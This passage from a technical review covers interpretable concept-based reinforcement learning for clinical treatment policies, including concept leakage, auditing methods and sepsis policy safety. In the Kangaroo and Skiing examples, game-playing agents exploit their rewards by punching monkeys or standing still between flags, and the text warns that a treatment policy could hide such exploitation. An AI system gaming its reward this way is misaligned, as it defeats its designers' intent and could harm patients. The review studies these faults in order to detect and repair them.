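DRS can only choose from the candidate concepts it receives, so it can't choose "fluid on the lungs" if nobody has thought of it. Some researchers therefore try to find candidates in the data.

Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) observe in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* that quite different sets of concepts can explain the same data equally well. Their method generates many sets, discards those that predict poorly, and keeps a few that differ as much as possible for an expert to choose from. They first tested it on an artificial dataset with seven valid explanations. The best versions found six of them in 20 proposals, while versions that grouped similar proposals and took the middle of each group found only one.

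The researchers then tested the method on measurements from MIMIC-III at 2,252 time points. They defined five concepts themselves, each a cut-off for one vital sign, and an alarm that sounded when at least two signs were abnormal. The method had to rediscover the concepts using only the measurements and the alarm. It found four but missed blood pressure, even when the researchers gave it the concept for breathing rate as a start. The test was easy because each concept depended on a single number in the data. Blood pressure would also be the most important of the five concepts for a policy on vasopressors. No experts took part, so the study didn't test whether doctors could choose well from such proposals.

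Language models can propose concepts that nobody recorded as numbers. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) uses one to find concepts in hospital notes. The method removes one concept from the current list and gives the language model a summary of half the patients, from which it suggests replacements. The method then tests the new list on the other half of the patients and accepts it if it explains their outcomes at least as well as the old one. If the new list explains them half as well, the method accepts it half the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

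They applied this to predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital, training on 1,000 patients and testing on 500. Adding four concepts from the notes to an existing model raised its score from 0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty interval for the new score ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts from other methods. The clinicians liked concepts such as "substance dependence", which doctors often mention in notes but rarely enter in a table.

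However, a good predictor is not necessarily a good concept for a treatment policy. "History of frequent hospital admissions", one of the proposed concepts, may help predict another admission without helping a doctor decide what to do about it. "Follow-up appointments scheduled" is more useful, because the hospital can act on it. The concepts also took the form "Does the note mention …?", so a "no" could mean either that the patient doesn't have the problem or that the doctor didn't write it down.

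Other methods learn concepts first and name them afterwards. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) does this for teams of programs in a combat game. It names each learned concept after the input that most influenced it, for example "movement direction". Forcing individual concepts on or off had very different effects on how well the team played. As with C16 in *Prism*, this shows that a concept influences the policy, but its name describes only its main input. Learned concepts can also harm performance. Suppressing three of those in *Prism* made the program win more often.

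### Who should approve the list

Current medical projects often ask clinicians to approve a finished list of concepts. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose the measurements that would determine the reward in three intensive care tasks. The model received statistics on each measurement, including how strongly it was associated with death and with treatment. It made its selection several times, and clinicians then double-checked the measurements that received enough votes. Xu and colleagues say that the repeated votes simulate the knowledge of multiple clinicians. But repeated answers from one model tend to miss the same things, while a kidney specialist and an intensive care nurse would probably notice different omissions.

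Reviewers can also judge the concepts on a list more easily than they can notice a missing one. Three sepsis studies omitted earlier doses of fluid and vasopressors, and when Lu and colleagues left them out, their policy recommended far more of both. Every remaining variable was medically sensible, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

Developers could use the distances that DRS calculates to find the pairs of patients who are furthest apart but have the same concept values, then ask clinicians what distinguishes them. For the two patients who differ only in whether they have fluid on the lungs, a doctor would probably name the missing concept at once. Clinicians should also contribute pairs of patients they would treat differently despite a small estimated distance, because these can expose errors in the action values. Nobody has yet tested either exercise.

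Some decisions about the list require ethical or clinical judgement as well as statistics. DRS might select "has private insurance" if it separates patients with very different outcomes, but doctors and patients may still refuse to let insurance influence a dose of noradrenaline. They may also insist on a concept that rarely changes the advice, such as a severe drug allergy, because the few cases in which it matters could be fatal. Clinicians who will use the policy, including some who did not help to build it, should therefore be able to add or remove concepts. The developers should then retrain the policy and report how each change affects its performance.

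## How information can bypass the meaning of the concepts

A concept predictor often outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, and the exact score can carry information unrelated to the concept's meaning. Researchers call this *leakage*. Clinicians who approve a list of concepts expect the policy to use only what those concepts mean. But if they remove "has private insurance" from the list, insurance could still affect a patient's dose through the scores of the remaining concepts.

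### Two scores that both mean "yes"

Suppose a concept policy includes "low blood pressure" but not "raised lactate", and the screen shows "yes" whenever a concept's score is above 0.5. Two patients have the same low blood pressure, but only one has high lactate. During training, the predictor has learned to score "low blood pressure" at 0.62 when lactate is normal and 0.63 when it is high. The rest of the policy, *f*, has learned to recommend fluid when that score is above 0.625 and noradrenaline when it is below.

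| Patient | Score for "low blood pressure" | What the doctor reads | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 0.63 | Yes | Fluid |
| Normal lactate | 0.62 | Yes | Noradrenaline |
| Normal lactate, doctor confirms "yes" | 1 | Yes | Fluid |
| Normal lactate, doctor enters "no" | 0 | No | Noradrenaline |

The stated reason, low blood pressure, is true of both patients, so it can't explain why their advice differs. The policy also responds wrongly to a doctor's corrections. If she confirms that the second patient's pressure is low, she adds no new fact, yet the advice switches to fluid. If she instead enters "no", the policy still recommends noradrenaline, a drug for raising blood pressure.

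A real network would probably spread such information over many scores, which makes it harder to spot. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that readers can no longer interpret a leaky score as the probability that the concept is present. A score of 0.62 for "fluid on the lungs" might depend partly on the lungs and partly on something else.

### The first demonstrations

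Two 2021 studies of image models showed the problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' study, but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. One concept alone is a fairly poor predictor of arthritis severity. Models that received its true value made a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 3, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, should have done no better, but their errors were only 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the single predicted score already carried most of the information the model needed from the image.

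*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the concept predictor separately is not enough to stop information from bypassing the meaning of the concepts. Separate training had seemed like an easy remedy because models trained that way did about as well as the true concept allowed. The researchers removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a predictor on the rest for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network nevertheless used the predictor's two scores to do this with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

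The scores worked because they reflect how close an image is to the concept's boundary. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it may get a slightly higher score for "is a four" even though neither is a four. The predictor was never trained on the odd-or-even task, but the second network learned to use these differences to solve it.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. The model had to predict whether at least two of three independent statements were true, but it had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer half the time and otherwise leave even odds, which gives a score of 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its concept scores for the two statements also encoded information about the third.

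### Why the concepts did not form a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues called their design a "concept bottleneck" because all the information the model uses is supposed to pass through the concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training never creates a bottleneck. It rewards a score for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't prevent the score from containing other information as well. In the extreme case, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

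In their terms, a score *Z* for concept *C* is free of leakage if

$$I(Z;X\mid C)=0$$

where *X* is the raw input and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once someone knows the true value of the concept, the score should tell them nothing more about the patient or image. The scores 0.62 and 0.63 fail this test because, among patients with low blood pressure, they reveal lactate.

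To measure leakage, the researchers left some known attributes off the concept list and used two networks to predict them. One network received the true concepts, and the other also received the model's scores. The difference between their results shows what share of the uncertainty about the hidden attributes the scores removed.

Their remedy adds a penalty to training. Each concept gets a fixed target, 3 if it is true and −3 if it is false, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the model's value and the target. This would pull all patients with low blood pressure towards the same value, whatever their lactate. Training also adds random noise to every value, which blurs differences as small as the one between 0.62 and 0.63. The table compares an ordinary concept model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

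| Images | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

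In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape, but the listed concepts give little information about shape. The ordinary models still got nearly every answer right, so their concepts can't have been the real reason for the answers. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the loss of accuracy is not a defect, because it shows how accurate a model can be when it uses only the concepts.

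The remedy was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and removed hardly any of the hidden information. The measure of hidden information also misses some leakage, because it covers only attributes other than the shape, such as the colour of the floor. With the weakest penalty, the measured hidden information in Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, so information about the shape must still have been leaking.

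### Other ways an explanation can fail

Three other failures can look like leakage to a doctor but have different causes. In the table, the policy is advising on the woman with pneumonia.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Effect of correcting the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The score for "fluid on the lungs" also reflects her lactate | Unpredictable |
| Residual connection | Developers let unlabelled information from her record reach the decision directly | Leaves the unlabelled part unchanged |
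| Missing concept | No concept covers her low oxygen saturation, so the policy ignores it | Cannot supply the missing fact |
| Wrong prediction | The policy takes her pneumonia for fluid on the lungs | Usually improves the advice |

Developers deliberately add a *residual connection*, an unlabelled channel, usually because their concept list is too short. Zabounidis and colleagues report that in the robots' game of tag, a policy without the concepts for direction and distance won only 23% of simulated games, compared with 83% for a policy with the full list. Adding a residual connection raised the first policy's win rate to 51%.

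*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that such a channel must contain no information about the concepts, or the policy may rely entirely on the channel and ignore the concepts. Both projects tried to ensure this by removing correlations between the two. This is a weak safeguard, since Mahinpei and colleagues removed correlations in a digit model and could still predict each concept from parts of the network meant for something else.

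An explanation can be completely accurate even when a concept is missing. If a policy receives only yes-or-no concept values, those values account for everything it did, but they don't show the doctor that the policy had no information about the patient's oxygen. Missing concepts also encourage leakage, because encoding a fact in the values of other concepts helps a jointly trained model most when that fact has no concept of its own.

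Corrections were designed to fix wrong concept predictions, and in *LICORICE* they raised reward. If replacing predicted values with true ones makes a policy do worse, leakage is a likely cause, though *f* may also have adapted to the predictor's usual mistakes.

### What changes when decisions follow one another

An arthritis grader is trained to match a known right answer for each X-ray, whereas a jointly trained treatment policy is trained on future reward, which favours concept scores that encode anything useful for predicting that reward. If the reward is based on survival, this could include almost any sign of how ill the patient is.

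*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a thesis on teams of programs that learn to play games, tested jointly trained policies for leakage. At every step of one game, the researcher replaced all the concept estimates with the true values. Average reward fell very slightly, which suggests some leakage but not much. The thesis also compared joint training with a version in which reward could not change the concept predictor. In a cooking game, both versions earned about the same reward, so joint training had no obvious advantage that leakage might explain.

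One possible defence is to put more weight on concept accuracy during training, but in the thesis too much weight hurt performance. Policies performed as well as ordinary networks when the weight was 0.5 or less and did worse above 0.75. At 5 or more, reward fell to zero in all but the easiest cooking game. The thesis also kept concept accuracy out of the reward, so that the programs would not avoid situations in which concepts were hard to predict. A hospital policy rewarded for concept accuracy might favour treatments that keep patients easy to describe.

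Hidden information can also pass through a policy's memory. Many policies, including those of Zabounidis and colleagues, have recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) computes concepts from the internal state of a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings change. Some memory is necessary, since nobody can tell from a single reading whether a patient has been on a high dose for hours. But with memory, a patient's afternoon score for "low blood pressure" could depend on that morning's lactate. An auditor who compares the score only with the current measurements would miss this.

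If *f* has a memory as well, even yes-or-no values can together carry detailed information. Five values at each of 18 steps give 90 signals, enough in principle to identify an individual patient. A correction at one step would also not remove what *f* had stored from earlier steps.

### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before *f* receives it. Both 0.62 and 0.63 become "yes", and the lactate signal disappears. Rounding lowers accuracy slightly when the concepts are informative and much more when they are not. In Almudévar and colleagues' comparison, two designs of this kind identified 75.5% and 73.5% of the birds, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary concept model. They identified about 24% of the MPI3D shapes, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model.

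Rounding does not stop all leakage. A predictor could label a borderline pressure of 66 "low" when lactate is high and "normal" when it isn't. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each a random division of the images, could together reveal a surprising amount about the digits. A longer list of concepts therefore leaves more room for leakage and gives a doctor more to check.

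Separate training removes the pressure to distort the concepts, but if *f* trains on the predicted scores, it can still use information in them beyond the concepts' meaning, as the digit experiment showed. Independent training avoids this by training *f* on the true concept values, so *f* never learns to use the extra information in the scores' decimals, but it requires labels for those true values.

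Researchers disagree about whether penalizing leakage lowers accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its penalty reduced leakage and raised accuracy in six kinds of concept model. That penalty spares information that helps predict the answer, whereas the one from Almudévar and colleagues removes everything beyond the concept itself. Sparing this information may explain the better accuracy, but it could also leave the leakage that matters most to an auditor. One of the paper's two leakage scores measures only whether a model's values for different concepts are more closely related than the concepts themselves.

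### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which supplies information missing from the list but stays separate from the concept values that people correct.

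To encourage this separation, he adds a training step in which the model receives the true value of every concept and is penalised if its final answer is still wrong. The model can most easily reduce the penalty by taking the listed facts from the concept values and using the other channels for what is missing. He tested this on bird identification, using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts and a residual channel of 500 unlabelled values. The model identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for an independently trained model without the channel, and also responded better to corrections.

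Both models ended with a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare how they weighted their inputs. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, about as many as the lists from two copies of the strict model that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training step, the lists shared only 2.0.

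This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections, but weaker evidence about explanations, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users of such a model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, and argues that a partial explanation is still useful. He also considers it a legitimate concern that leaked information may be a misleading shortcut, or may stop corrections from working when conditions change. He regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general, but a hospital would still have to deal with them. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting controlled leakage about the answer but rejecting any leakage between concepts.

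For a treatment policy, it matters a lot what the extra information is. Doctors might welcome a hidden sign of heart failure but object to a hidden sign of insurance status, and they can't accept one and refuse the other if the channel is unlabelled.

### Tests an auditor could run

An auditor can start by comparing a model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's surplus over that limit. If the true concepts allow 75% accuracy and the model reaches 82%, the surplus is 7 points. The test can miss leakage when the predictor also makes mistakes. For example, a model that loses 10 points through wrong concepts and gains 8 through leakage would reach 73% and show no surplus. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the comparison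 more sensitive by starting with the concepts least related to the answer, where any surplus is easier to see.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a harsher test. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or the answer, and retrained the model. If the retrained model still answers well, the information must be bypassing the meaning of the concepts. This tests a training method more than a finished policy, since the auditor has to train a new policy.

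A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. An ordinary concept model scored 0.052 and an "energy-based" one scored 0.002. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image itself, so it doesn't need extra information in its concepts. In the Shapes3D test by Almudévar and colleagues, the same type of model retained 47% of the hidden information, slightly more than a network with no concepts.

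For a treatment policy, an auditor could also group past patients by their yes-or-no concept values and look for groups in which the advice differs between patients. If the policy has no memory and no randomness, these differences must come from the exact scores or from a residual connection. Some may be reasonable, because a score of 0.51 can reflect real doubt. The auditor could then check whether lactate, insurance or the admitting hospital predicts which advice patients in the same group receive.

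No published study appears to have measured leakage in a concept policy for medicine. In the insulin experiment by Raman and colleagues, the original concepts were fixed cut-offs, so a network had no scores in which to encode extra information.

Hospitals could use cut-offs in the same way wherever a concept depends on a recorded number, but "fluid on the lungs" would still need a network to read the X-ray. The network's score could reveal, for example, that the image came from a portable machine, which staff use for patients too ill to be moved. To test for this, an auditor could check whether the score, and the resulting advice, differ between portable and fixed machines among patients whom radiologists agree have no fluid on the lungs.

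## Finding and repairing faults in a learned policy

A policy can give bad advice even when every concept value is correct and nothing leaks, because it may respond to the wrong concepts. Corrections like those Raman and colleagues simulated don't help here, since they change only the current decision. Someone has to notice the faulty rule, work out where it came from and change the policy. The clearest examples come from games, where researchers can check a suspected fault by altering the game.

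### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down and try to hit a ball past each other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe a policy that scored well at Pong while largely ignoring the ball.

Software listed the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours, and fixed formulas used this list to compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learned to play from these relations, and the researchers then converted the network into a decision tree. Most of these concepts are numbers rather than yes-or-no statements, but a person can still check them against the screen.

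A reader can follow the questions in the tree that lead to any move. In one Pong position, the tree chose its move mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers could explain this only after noticing that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. They sampled every tenth of 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball, so a policy that stays level with the paddle is nearly always level with the ball. The paddle may also be the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

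Researchers often inspect game-playing networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the output. For ordinary networks trained on Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but did not show how the networks used them.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the concept policies and the ordinary networks fell to about the level of random play. A missing object might confuse a network for other reasons, so they also made a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They conclude from both versions that importance maps can't be trusted to reveal this kind of fault.

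To repair the policy, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new policy could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game it averaged 17.5 points out of 21, compared with 17.2 before the repair and 16.4 for an ordinary network. The fault had not shown in the original score, but the tree gave the researchers a reason to test the policy with the opponent hidden. The same test could have been run without a readable policy.

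Deleting a concept is not always this safe. In another game, Boxing, the average score fell from 97 to 69 when the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant. When Lu and colleagues left earlier drug doses out of their sepsis policy's inputs, the policy recommended far too much of both drugs. Yet a sepsis policy that is given those doses might rely on them much as the Pong policy relied on the opponent, since doctors adjust doses to the patient's condition. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a gentler repair in Pong by adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Policies trained with that reward did not rely on the opponent, even though it was still in their inputs.

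### When the reward is at fault

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her young. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so policies tend to learn to stay there and punch. This behavior results from the reward, not from a fault in the concepts.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the young kangaroo. The agent earned it by moving up, and by moving left or right depending on the floor, so the reward came close to specifying the route. The repaired policy completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 without the extra reward. An ordinary network scored about 13,300 on an older version of the game, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy does what the designers wanted.

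Such a repair can create a new fault. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags down a slope. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's position relative to the next two flags, and the policy learned to stop between them and stay there. They then added a reward for speed. The final policy scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without the extra rewards and −4,336 for a human player. The fault was easy to spot because the skier visibly stood still. A treatment policy that exploits its reward could be harder to catch because its doses might look ordinary.

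These experiments covered nine games, with three training runs for each version of a policy. The researchers acted as their own experts, choosing which concepts to delete and writing the extra rewards. The object data were also nearly perfect, because the software read them from the game's memory instead of recognising objects on the screen. When the team made the software miss 5% of objects and added small errors to the positions, performance held up in every game except Kangaroo. But they ran that test on the neural networks, before converting them into trees. Hospital policies would have to work with much worse data, because a concept such as "fluid on the lungs" can't be read directly from a computer's memory in the same way.

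### Changing a concept and watching the action

Hiding the opponent was a causal test, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. *Prism*, the study of the board game Go, ran a causal test on concepts. Its author, Thomas Pravetz, sorted a network's internal activity into 64 clusters and trained a second network that received only the cluster number. Swapping the cluster number changed the move in 69.4% of cases, and for half the positions it did so at least 80% of the time.

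The 69.4% figure measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. The cluster number must determine the second network's choice whatever the test shows, because that network has no other information about the board. The test would be more informative for a policy with a residual connection, where a concept might have no influence.

How often a concept is active is a poor guide to its importance. When Pravetz replaced one concept's moves at a time with random ones, replacing C16's had the largest effect, even though C47 was active more than twice as often.

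| Concept disabled | Share of positions where it is active | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |

An auditor with little time should therefore start with C16. In a hospital, a concept such as a severe drug allergy could also be rare yet decide whether a patient survives. The test only measures how much random moves hurt in certain positions, so it can't show whether the policy's usual moves there are good.

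The win rates also come from playing an easy opponent. On the same 7-by-7 board, another of Pravetz's programs assigned every position to a single cluster and still won 98% of its games. The clusters themselves changed considerably when he repeated the clustering from other random starting points, so another run might have no equivalent of C16. When he applied the method to Breakout, a game of hitting a ball at a wall, the score fell from 15.1 per life to 0.3, the same as for random play. The clusters were based on still images, which don't show where the ball is heading, so the policy couldn't distinguish situations that needed opposite moves.

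### Turning a network into a tree

Tests of single decisions can miss faults in situations nobody thought to try. To check a whole policy, researchers often convert it into a form that a computer can analyse completely. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm designed for this purpose, which Delfosse and colleagues used to make their decision trees.

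VIPER is a form of distillation that starts from a neural network with estimated action values. It first trains a decision tree to copy the network's recorded actions. The tree then plays and, because it makes mistakes, reaches states the network might never have reached. VIPER labels each new state with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and trains another tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

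Imitating every decision equally well would waste much of the tree on choices that hardly matter. VIPER therefore picks training examples in proportion to the weight

$$w(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where *V\** is the value of following the network from state *s* and the second term is the value of the worst action there. Take the two hypothetical patients who differ only in whether they have fluid on the lungs. For the patient with clear lungs, fluid has an action value of 58 and noradrenaline 50, so the weight is 8. For the other patient the values are 33 and 50, so the weight is 17. The tree sees the second patient about twice as often in training, because the wrong drug would do more harm.

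This kept the trees below 1,000 nodes, where a node is a question or a final answer. They were about a tenth the size of trees from an earlier method that ignored action values, and they played a version of Pong perfectly. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapted the algorithm to several programs acting at once.

In an evenly balanced tree of a thousand nodes, a person can trace one decision through about nine questions, but reviewing the whole policy still means reading some 500 paths. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER trees often grow too large for people to work through by hand. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could verify, and a computer can easily handle a tree of this size.

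They showed this on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, where they wanted to prove that the policy never misses the ball. Both the tree and the ball's motion follow simple linear rules within each region of the game, so this property can be written as a long logical formula. A solver then searches for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball fails to return there within 40 steps. If there is none, the ball always comes back, and the policy never misses it.

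The solver found a counterexample. The researchers made the paddle slightly longer, and the proof then succeeded. This fix changed the game rather than the policy, and a hospital can't change its patients to suit a policy. The proof also needed exact rules for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues lacked such rules for the original Pong, so they could not prove the same thing there, and nobody has such rules for a patient with sepsis.

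### Checking a sepsis policy against a model

Researchers can still use records to estimate how patients' conditions tend to change, and check a policy against those estimates. Gross did this with COOL-MC, a program that combines reinforcement learning with *model checking*, which automatically calculates whether, or how often, a system meets a stated condition. The patient model has 717 states, nearly all of them clusters like the AI Clinician's, and the same 25 dose combinations. For each state and dose combination, it gives the probability of moving to every other state.

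Once a policy has fixed one action for each state, its chance of survival from any state *s* follows from

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,p(s')$$

where *p* is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Gross illustrates this with a tiny model. One treatment leads to immediate recovery in 30% of cases and to a second state in 70%, and 80% of patients in the second state survive. The chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. Another treatment kills 60% of patients at once and sends the rest to the second state, so only 32% survive. No policy in this model can do better than 86% or worse than 32%.

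COOL-MC makes the same calculation for the full model. It can also analyze the intermediate states, because it labels each cluster by its average measurements. For example, "High SOFA" marks the quarter of clusters with the worst organ failure.

| Outcome in the model | Lowest chance under any policy | Highest chance under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without ever having a high SOFA score | 29.9% | 46.7% |
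| High SOFA score and high lactate at the same time | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy the model checker had found. He trained it further with a *shield*, a program that blocks unwanted actions, which replaced any choice that was not among the best. The finished policy reached the maximum survival rate of 87.5%. In the model, it gives 54% of patients maximum fluid without vasopressors at some point, and 22% survive without any drugs.

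This is the policy that relied mainly on previous doses. The fluid dose from the last four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of the states, and Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts whatever the patient has just received. If so, the fault closely resembles the one in Pong. In the records, a doctor chose each dose after observing the patient, so the dose carried information about the patient. Once the policy chooses the doses, the previous dose mainly reflects the policy's own last decision.

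A less worrying explanation is that the network uses the average fluid dose simply to identify the cluster, like a row number. The network only ever receives about 716 different lists of averages, one for each cluster, so this would work if the average dose differs between nearly all clusters. Such a policy would still be fragile with real patients, whose measurements never match a cluster's averages exactly. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor could vary the earlier dose, keep the other measurements the same, and see whether the advice changes in a consistent direction.

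The probabilities in the table are exact for the model, but the model comes from the same hospital records as the AI Clinician. Some of them look odd to a doctor. In the model, even the worst possible policy saves 63% of patients, although a doctor who deliberately chose harmful doses would surely save fewer. Doctors almost never give such doses, so the records can't show their effects. Gross also reports that no policy can keep the chance of low blood pressure under 53%, but that figure includes patients who already have it when they arrive.

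The dependence on records matters most when the same model is used to both train and test the policy. Suppose the records make it look safe to leave the sickest patients untreated, as they did for Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm. The policy would learn to leave those patients untreated, and the model checker would report that this works. Gross says the model is a benchmark for algorithms and should not guide treatment.

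Model checking is more convincing for questions that don't depend on survival estimates. Gross gives the example of asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report an answer. The probability would still depend on the model, but a doctor could judge the advice without trusting an estimate of who survives.

### Hazards that doctors define

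In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the safety of the AI Clinician. The team, which included several of its developers, worked with expert clinicians to define four hazards, each a clear case of too much or too little of a drug. Two of the hazards use central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the blood vessels are.

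| Hazard | Decisions where it could occur | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with mean arterial pressure under 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, with mean arterial pressure over 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with mean arterial pressure up to 55 and central venous pressure up to 5 | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose, with normal blood pressure, central venous pressure of at least 15 and more than 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

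Among 984,269 decisions in the records, doctors made 21,489 that met at least one of these definitions. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, and the difference on withholding fluid was not statistically significant.

Doctors committed the first hazard more than half the time, which is a reason to doubt the definition. This hazard accounts for nearly three quarters of their total. Festor and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave very low blood pressure untreated when the patient had little organ failure and low lactate, so they may have judged that the patient was coping. Some of the patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the team had tried to exclude them. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure far above normal on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. A policy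 with fewer "hazards" than the doctors may therefore be safer, or it may lack information that justified an exception.

The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they chose by trial and error, and kept the final reward for survival or death. The new version recommended low doses of vasopressors more often and made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors. But this was only 1,150 fewer than the original AI Clinician, a drop of about 6%.

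The clusters may explain why the penalty had so little effect. If the retrained version groups patients as the original did, it gives everyone in a cluster the same advice. Suppose 10% of the patients in a cluster have a mean arterial pressure under 55. Withholding treatment is a hazard only for them, so the average penalty across the cluster is 3 points, which is small compared with a reward that ranges from −100 to 100. If "mean arterial pressure under 55" were a concept, the policy could treat these patients differently, and an auditor could look up every combination in which that concept is true.

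A hospital could also use a shield at the bedside, software that compares each recommendation with the four hazard definitions and blocks any that match. This would reduce the number of hazards to zero, but it would also block treatment that a doctor had good reasons for, and someone would have to decide what the policy should recommend instead. A penalty allows exceptions, but the policy can make sensible ones only if its state contains the reasons for them.

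A list of hazards covers only what its writers thought of. Zhang and colleagues read their decision regions and found advice to leave the most severe hypotension untreated, which would often match the first hazard. But a policy that stopped both drugs for the woman with pneumonia would not meet any of the four definitions in the table, because her mean arterial pressure is 58. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating their comparison with a range of blood pressure thresholds. They also say a complete system should cover the hazard of giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. To test for fluid on the lungs, an auditor would first need a reliable concept for it.

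Retraining lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, partly because the estimate includes the penalties. The study did not examine whether patients would do better if doctors avoided the four hazards. It shows that doctors can turn their concerns into tests that run on nearly a million decisions, which is useful even without agreement on the best treatment for sepsis.

### Similar rules, different behaviour

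After a repair, a hospital would want to know what else has changed. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, found that comparing the rules of the old and new policies can mislead. The paper divides auditability into six properties and argues that a system can have one without the others.

| Property | What an auditor tests | What success does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replaying it gives the same results | Why the policy acted as it did |
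| Lossless coding | Whether the full log can be rebuilt from a compressed version | That anyone can understand the policy |
| Rule coverage | How many new situations the extracted rules apply to | That the policy is correct |
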